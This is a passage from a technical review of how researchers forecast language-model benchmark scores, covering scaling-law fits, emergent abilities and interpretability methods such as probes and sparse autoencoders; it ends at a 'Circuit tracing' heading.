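L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over b, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose b is 25%, a is 75 points, k is 10 and L₀ is 0.8. If the large model's loss is close to 0.8, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by almost 4 points. At a loss of 1.3, the same error changes the score by only 0.1 points. But if a forecaster's small models all have losses near 1.3, they will all score close to 25%, which gives little indication of where the steep part of the curve begins.

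### Why a better model can score no better

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty. Evaluators often take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the result depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. The table shows three imaginary models answering a question with three options. Each model's probabilities add up to less than one because the model also gives some probability to other text.

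| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the first wrong answer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the second wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the right answer (nats) | 2.30 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Right answer's share of the three options | 37% | 44% | 44% |
| Result | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

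Large model A gives the right answer four times as much probability as the small model does, but it scores no better because it gives one of the wrong answers even more. Large model B has the same loss on the right answer as A, but it gets the question right because it splits the remaining probability between the two wrong answers. A forecast based only on that loss can't distinguish A from B.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log probability of the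 right answer. It was that high for only about 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

Wrong answers also tend to become more probable as compute grows, perhaps because better models learn what a plausible answer looks like. But the increase varies widely, and among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones differed by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

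They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is competing with the right answer. Even so, some benchmark averages may be predictable within a single model family. If the models all learn from the same text, the wrong options may receive probability in a similar way at every size, and a curve fitted to the family's scores can account for the effect. That curve could fail for a family trained on different text.

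### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute and c is the floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to it.

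OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval's programming problems. For this it skipped the loss and used a formula that relates compute directly to the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k).

The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. It then extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training finished. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

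These were real forecasts over a large range of compute, but they covered a narrow set of abilities. The method works only for problems that every small model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts. So it can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail, which is often what a safety evaluator needs to know. The average log pass rate also doesn't determine the ordinary score. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems has the same average log pass rate as one that passes each 30% of the time, but their ordinary scores are 50% and 30%.

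OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, compute or training data, so outsiders can't repeat any of these forecasts.

### Forecasts for open models

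Meta's researchers used the two-stage method for the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how they fitted the first stage to models trained with up to 10²² operations and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is 3,800 times as many. For the second stage, they added the older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small runs. This gave them points further along the sigmoid, but the Llama 2 models had different training data and a different vocabulary. The forecast slightly underestimated the final score on ARC Challenge, the only benchmark for which the report shows the result.

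Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast the task scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models used about 1% of the compute of the two large ones. The large models also trained on more tokens per parameter (roughly 570 and 380, compared with at most 200 for the small ones), so the forecast had to extrapolate in both model size and tokens per parameter.

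For both large models, the forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores on four of the eight main benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. Predicting scores from size and data in a single step gave an average error of over 30 points.

The next table shows where the errors arose for the 7-billion-parameter model, with each error given as a percentage of the true value. The middle column gives the second stage's error when the researchers supplied the model's actual task loss.

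| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in score from the actual loss | Error of both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC Challenge, the two errors compounded. On BoolQ, which the researchers left out of their main eight tasks because its results were noisy, large errors in the separate stages mostly cancelled out, making the final forecast look much more reliable than it was. A forecaster should therefore check each stage separately.

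The best intermediate quantity also depended on the benchmark. Using the average loss on general web text instead of the task loss reduced the prediction error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the task loss as a general rule, but nobody would have known in advance which loss to use for these two benchmarks.

They also suggest that the forecast for a benchmark is likely to be poor if its task loss fluctuates a lot near the end of a small model's training. Across ten benchmarks, the size of the fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the second stage's error. Most of this correlation comes from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without WinoGrande, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33, so the fluctuations are only a rough warning of a poor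 forecast.

### How often the relation holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues tried to measure how often the method works, which successful forecasts on a few chosen benchmarks don't show. They re-examined results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to classify.

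Lourie and colleagues count a score as irregular if it stays flat and then climbs along a sigmoid, even though the two-stage method fits a sigmoid. They exclude such tasks because the curve is hard to extrapolate. That is reasonable if all the small models are on the flat part of the curve, but less so if some are already on the rising part. The 39% therefore estimates how often the simplest method works, and a forecaster with some small models on the rising part might do better.

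Besides the reversal on CoQA, the researchers found that the relationship between loss and HellaSwag score depended heavily on which held-out text they used to measure the loss. When they used C4 web pages, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve. When they used computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at any given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, and training on code lowers a model's loss on code without helping it continue everyday descriptions.

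The experimental setup mattered even when the held-out text was the same. *DataDecide*, the collection of models trained on 25 datasets, also used ten of the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. One difference was that Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. BoolQ scores showed no visible trend in *DataDecide*, but only because those models covered a narrow range of losses. A trend appeared in the wider range that Gadre and colleagues tested.

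Lourie and colleagues concede that they used data from only two projects, which may share biases. They also limit their claim to current practice and say that better techniques might make these forecasts reliable, just as better techniques made neural networks routine to train. Hyperparameter tuning may be one such technique. Their later *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that forecasts of task scores inherit the tuning problems of loss forecasts and make them worse, but it doesn't test this idea on the 46 tasks.

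### Where scores scale more regularly

Scores follow simpler patterns when researchers control more of the setup. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) keeps the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and predicts accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. It finds that the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in compute. Suppose a model has 40% accuracy, so the negative natural logarithm of its accuracy is 0.92. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this number by 0.8, accuracy rises to 48%, then 56%, then 63%.

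This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, whose one-step forecasts had errors of over 30 points. But their large models had many more tokens per parameter than their small ones, and a one-step forecast probably also needs the right formula. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* extends its law to different ratios of tokens to parameters. Averaging over tasks also helps: Bhagia and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues could predict the average error over 17 tasks from the loss, even though many of the individual tasks behaved irregularly.

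Tests in which the model writes its own answer avoid the problem of competing wrong options. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied these in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They gave Pythia models 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. They measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred. Their formula was

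−log(pass-at-k) = E + A/C^α,

with separate constants for each k.

On GSM8K, the exponent α rose from about 0.12 to 0.38 as the number of attempts increased, and E fell to zero at around a hundred attempts. To test the formula's forecasts, the researchers fitted it to models trained with less compute and predicted the result of the one trained with the most, which had 12 billion parameters. The forecast was reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts. Even then, the error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

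The fitted value of E also shows that such a formula can mislead when applied outside the model family it was fitted to. For a single attempt on GSM8K, E was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or 14%. A second formula, with separate terms for size and data, fitted the same models more closely but put the ceiling at 2%. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, though OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in pretraining and gave the model worked examples in its prompt. The ceilings apply at most to models trained on Pythia's data and tested under the same conditions, and they may not hold even for those.

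Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. The constants in this formula barely changed even when it was fitted only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. That stability would be useful for long-range forecasts, but the formula's predictions were no more accurate overall, and using it still requires forecasting the probability that the target model will give to the worked solutions.

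### Learning from models that others have trained

Training a new series of small models is expensive, so some researchers use the published scores of existing ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) traces one such approach, observational scaling laws, to Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used benchmark scores from about 100 public models. They assume that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences in scores. They give each model a value for each ability, then relate these values to training compute, allowing for some model families gaining more ability than others from the same compute.

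A forecaster can use the ability values to predict scores on a harder benchmark and include models from many developers. But a new family's efficiency is unknown until someone has trained and tested at least one of its models. Efficiency also combines the effects of data, architecture and tuning in one number, so the method doesn't show which of them makes a family better.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also relies on existing models. Zhang and colleagues fitted sigmoid curves to results from about 7,000 models to estimate, for a given amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. For 10²⁴ operations, they estimate a score of 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems, and 42% on GPQA (difficult science questions).

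If a curve fitted to models from one period still held for the next, 98% of the new models should score below it. The share that did differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average. But a single constant for each benchmark, which ignores compute, was off by only 3.6 points. The researchers compared old and new models only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the results don't show that the curves hold for much larger models.

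*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a neural network makes the forecasts. The network learns from 144 training runs in *DataDecide*. It takes in the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the model's probabilities for 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and predicts scores for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. Sigmoid curves based on the average loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss, so all of that error came from converting loss into scores.

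The predictor also worked on models outside its training data, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. It predicted which of two runs would end with the better score with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids.

About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network and the run's early scores, and the other 10% from the individual token probabilities. Giving the network the average loss instead of those probabilities produced no improvement over the early scores alone, which suggests that averaging discards information about abilities. But the method can't predict anything until a fifth of the training run is complete, so it can be used to monitor a run but not to forecast scores from the design factors. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks.

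### What post-training adds

Most of these forecasts leave out any training after pretraining. This seemed a minor omission in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human preferences. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining.

That assumption is no longer safe for every kind of test. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best post-trained models with the same compute on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction-following. Pretrained models also often scored lower than others trained with less compute, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

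Many models in that collection share a base model, so they have the same architecture, size, pretraining data and pretraining loss. Any difference in their true abilities must come from later training. Even a theory that predicted the pretraining loss exactly could not predict those differences from the loss alone.

Small models can also be a poor guide to how later training will affect large ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that adding the practice questions from GSM8K to the training data near the end of pretraining improved the GSM8K score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model by 24%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

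Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, needs a scaling curve of its own. A sigmoid in the amount of compute spent on this training is a natural choice, because the success rate can't exceed 100% and often levels off earlier. The difficulty is finding the ceiling from the early part of a run. Suppose a model starts at 20%, and two curves fit its early progress:

success rate = 20% + 40% × C/(C + 100)

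and

success rate = 20% + 70% × C/(C + 175).

After 10 units of compute, the curves give 23.6% and 23.8%, a difference too small for most tests to detect. After 1,000 units, they give 56% and 80%. To know which curve a model is following, a developer would have to train it for much longer or have some other reason to expect a particular ceiling. The curves' constants would also depend on the practice problems, the reward and the base model, so a curve fitted to one combination may not hold for another.

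Developers can also shift compute from pretraining to post-training, which makes forecasts based on total training compute less reliable. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but Epoch AI, the organisation behind the Capabilities Index, estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. If the estimate is right, a forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, although OpenAI released GPT-5 as the more capable model.

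The pretraining loss still matters because it reflects much of what a model has learned before post-training begins. But a forecast of the finished model also has to include the tasks, rewards and compute used in post-training. Han and colleagues' experiments with weight decay also showed that the lowest pretraining loss doesn't always give the best starting point. For reinforcement learning, pass-at-k might be a more useful starting measure than the loss. Training can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, and even one success in a hundred attempts gives it something to reinforce. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied only pretrained models, so someone would still have to test whether a model's pass rate over many attempts predicts its gains from later training.

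## Predicting abilities that appear suddenly

When all the small models score no better than guessing, researchers can't tell from those scores whether an ability will appear at the next size or never. Since 2022, they have argued about how often abilities appear suddenly and whether anyone could predict them.

### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating from smaller models.

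On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, until a model with 13 billion parameters did much better. In Google's LaMDA family, the same change came at 68 billion parameters. As Wei and colleagues stress, the same ability can therefore appear at different sizes in different models.

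Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat guessing without that change. Researchers could not tell from GPT-3's flat scores whether its design or its scale caused the failure.

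### How the metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Exact-match score |
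|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

From the second row to the last, the number of correct tokens rises by less than a quarter, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. A test with few questions exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 has a 91% chance of scoring zero and so appearing to lack the ability.

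The researchers checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens of the same answers needed correcting, the scores improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's pass rates also relied on detecting small success rates.

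Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims involved either exact match or right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice answers. This figure is weak evidence by itself, since these may be the most common ways to score a task. Stronger evidence is that the jumps disappeared when they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.

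The argument explains the shape of many curves, but not why accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.99 at one size rather than another. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they noted that this did not predict where the scores would start to rise. A forecaster still needs a scaling law for the task loss. The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. They also say that some abilities may really emerge.

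A smoother metric isn't always the right one, either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but improves steadily on a finer one. For practical purposes, it often should. An account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless for making a payment, so the exact-match score is the one to forecast.

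### Thresholds that remain on smoother metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested saved checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam test and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually rather than jumping.

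The bend remained on the two exam tests when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. The Brier score improved earlier, but this can happen without a model learning any answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. Giving each option 25% gets 0.75, so a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident. Their models' Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores might have the same cause.

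If loss sets the threshold, a smaller model can reach it with more data. If a threshold of 2.2 applied to the models used in the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters would reach it after about 100 billion tokens, and one with 3 billion after about 270 billion. But the 2.2 figure depends on the text and vocabulary Du and colleagues used, so other developers can't compare their losses with it directly. Someone also had to train a model past the threshold to find it, so the result helps predict which other models of the same kind will have a known ability, but not which ability will appear next.

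Architecture can produce a threshold too. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and offers this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The counterexample is good, but anyone who knows the required depth can predict the change exactly.

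### Models of one size that split into two groups

Most graphs of emergence show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

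As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. An invented example shows how this can look like a jump. Suppose successful runs always score 90% and failed ones 5%:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| Second | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
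| Largest | 75% | 69% | 90% |

A laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden improvement, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. The average score across training runs rises more smoothly, but it is misleading because no model in this example scores near the average of 56%. A useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and the likely score if it does.

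The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so it was not an effect of exact-match scoring. They also found a real threshold in model size, with successful runs first appearing abruptly at three layers when they varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone with one run per size would have overestimated the minimum size needed.

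Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the researchers imitated the effect of new random seeds in Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The loss on MMLU also fell into two groups, but the ordinary training loss did not.

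This is limited evidence about reasoning or knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the main difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. Replacing the final layers also only roughly imitates pretraining from a new seed. Van der Wal and colleagues found generally consistent scores across seeds in fifty small language models, so large splits may occur only for certain abilities, or only near a threshold.

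### Fine-tuning small models as an early warning

A small model may fail at a task because it saw too few examples in pretraining, not because it is too small to learn the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a task can make the ability to do it appear in smaller models.

A forecaster can extrapolate this shift to larger models. Suppose models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters all fail a test when given only a prompt, so their scores show no trend. With fine-tuning, they start to succeed after 10,000, 1,000 and 100 examples respectively. Each roughly threefold increase in size cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of ten. If this pattern continues, a model with about 30 billion parameters will need ten examples, few enough to fit in a prompt.

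The forecast still depends on extrapolating a fitted curve, and the model might learn a shortcut during fine-tuning that passes the test without the wider ability. The forecaster also has to choose the ability and collect examples of it in advance. This is feasible for a safety evaluator with a list of dangerous tasks, but the method can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Theories that predict jumps

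Some theories explain jumps by assuming that an ability requires several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) develops one such theory. In the simplest version, a task needs five skills and a model has each independently with probability q, so it can do the task with probability q⁵. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that the model can do the task rises from 3% to 59%.

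A task that needs several skills follows the same arithmetic as exact match, but the jump comes from a missing skill rather than strict scoring. Partial credit may not smooth out the jump, because a model that lacks one of the skills may get nothing right. Testing each skill separately would show the progress. In the discrete-skills theory of Michaud and colleagues, language models learn skills in order from most to least frequent, so the rarest skill a task needs would determine when the ability appears.

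Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how scattered connections join up, gives a sharper threshold. Suppose a model gradually learns facts that each link two concepts, out of a very large number of concepts. It might learn that a drug blocks an enzyme, and separately that the enzyme controls blood pressure. Assume it can answer a question about any two concepts connected by a chain of facts it has learned.

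Let c be the average number of known links per concept, placed at random, and let S be the share of concepts in the largest connected cluster. A concept lies outside this cluster only if none of its links leads into it. With an average of c links, each leading into the cluster with probability S, the chance of this is e^(−cS). Therefore

1 − S = e^(−cS).

This equation always has the solution S = 0, which is the only solution when c is 1 or less. The facts the model has learned then form many small groups, each containing a negligible share of the concepts. When c is above 1, a second solution appears and a large cluster forms. Two randomly chosen concepts are both in this cluster with probability S².

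| Average links per concept | Concepts in the largest cluster | Questions the model can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 0% | About 0% |
| 0.9 | About 0% | About 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

Between the first two rows, the number of individual facts the model knows almost doubles, but it still can't answer a typical question. A smoother metric on these questions would not help, because the model makes almost no progress on them. Someone counting the facts it knows would see steady progress, though, and could predict that the ability will appear when the count passes one link per concept.

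The percolation model is much harder to apply to a real language model. Some concepts have far more links than others, which lowers the threshold, and nobody has a list of the relevant links for ordinary text. A model may also know the facts but fail to combine them. In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test, even the best models correctly answered only about half the questions that required combining two facts in the prompt. The percolation model shows how steady learning could produce a sudden ability, but it can't yet predict the model size or amount of data at which a particular ability will appear.

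### Three meanings of emergence

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "emergent" for three different things. It can mean that nobody predicted an ability, that the ability goes from absent to strong over a small increase in scale, or that it has to be described at a higher level than the model's individual parts, as waves are described without tracking each water molecule.

The 2022 definition requires only that smaller models lack an ability and larger ones have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this is too broad because, by the same standard, almost any human ability would count, including a child's gradual learning of language. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea of a phase transition in language models rigorous. That seems too generous, because their definition doesn't specify which quantity should change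 or how sharply.

An abrupt change can be predictable. Water boils abruptly, but anyone who knows the air pressure can predict its boiling point. The retrieval task and the percolation model also change abruptly at points that can be calculated. Conversely, an ability can improve gradually and still surprise people because nobody measured it.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use the complex-systems definition of emergence, in which a few higher-level variables can replace a detailed account of the parts. Emergence in this sense would help a theory of capabilities.

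Havlík (2025) is more pessimistic in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that abilities belong to the network as a whole and that the network is too complex for anyone to predict, in practice, when they will appear. He cites experiments in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing a new set of random weights. Such sensitivity is a serious obstacle to predicting one run from its individual weights. It is a weaker argument against predicting averages or probabilities, because the loss usually follows a regular curve despite the same sensitivity, and Zhao and colleagues' success rates rose gradually.

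Only the first meaning, unforeseen, is a problem for a predictive theory, and only if nothing measurable in the data or in smaller models gave any sign of the ability before it appeared. An ability that surprised people in 2022 may have been predictable from a better metric, more seeds or some fine-tuning. None of these experiments shows that unpredictable abilities exist, but they can't rule them out, because each began with an ability that researchers already knew to look for.

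## Measuring internal representations

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can record every activation inside it, so a theory of mechanisms has plenty of numbers to predict. But the recordings don't show what the numbers represent. Suppose a theory predicts that a model will identify the animal in a question before it works out how many legs the animal has. To test this, researchers first have to work out how a vector of several thousand numbers represents the animal.

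In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's Claude models the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text alone can't show whether Claude represents a spider while working out the answer.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations. To build one for "spider", a researcher records a layer's activations on many prompts about spiders and many about other animals, then looks for a direction w that separates the two groups. The simplest choice for w is the difference between the two groups' average activations. For a new activation h, the probe's score is w · h, and a high score counts as "spider".

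If every spider prompt in the probe's training set mentions webs, the probe may only detect the word "webs". Varying the clues and the questions reduces this risk, but even a good probe shows only that the information is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude short passages, such as one in Spanish, and found the language's name in its activations both when Claude had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. When they replaced the internal "Spanish" with "French", Claude answered that the passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. A probe for "Spanish" would probably have given a high score during both tasks, although only naming the language depended on what the probe detected.

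### Interventions

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations during a run and checking whether the output changes. They can remove a direction (ablation), add one (steering), or copy in activations from a run on another prompt (patching).

For the web prompt, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the concepts "spider" and "ant" in Claude's activations. If the directions for the two concepts are perpendicular, and an activation measures 3.0 along "spider" and 0.2 along "ant", the swap changes these values to 0.2 and 3.0 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Making the swap at every position in the prompt changed Claude's top answer from "8" to "6".

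Claude could have given the new answer without looking up how many legs an ant has. If the "ant" direction overlaps with the direction for "6", the swap may have inserted the answer directly. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should start to work at the same depth. Over a set of similar prompts, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model was using that concept to compute the answer.

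Other misreadings are harder to rule out. A strong intervention can create activations that never occur in normal use, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it usually works. If an intervention has no effect, the model may have another copy of the information, or the researcher may have changed the wrong direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and swaps only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious alternative of examining what activates each neuron.

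One explanation is superposition, the overlap between features that Liu, Liu and Gore used to explain scaling laws. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If a model reads one feature of strength 1 while k others of the same strength are active, the interference is about √(k/4,096). This is about 0.08 when 25 other features are active, and about 1, as strong as the feature itself, when 4,096 are active. A model can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once.

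A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It is a small network that learns to turn an activation h into a long list of feature strengths, f, and then to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W, b, D and c are learned, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises active features. On the web prompt, a researcher would hope to find a few active features and to label them "spider", "legs" and "question about a number" after looking at other text that activates them.

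The penalty can distort what the autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents a spider as an "animal" direction plus a perpendicular "spins webs" direction, each with strength 1. An autoencoder that uses these two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. One that merges them into a single "spider" feature can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "animal" feature may not activate when the text is about spiders. This problem is called feature absorption. Someone who relied on the autoencoder's features would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent spiders as animals.

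The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which is the number of features available. A small dictionary might have one feature for all insects and spiders, while a larger one splits it into many. The number of features found therefore depends partly on that choice, so a theory can't be tested by whether it predicts that number.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists instability across random seeds, duplicated features and features that never activate among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations find different features, no prediction of "the model's features" can match both. A fairer test of a theory would compare its predictions only with features that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes.

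### Circuit tracing

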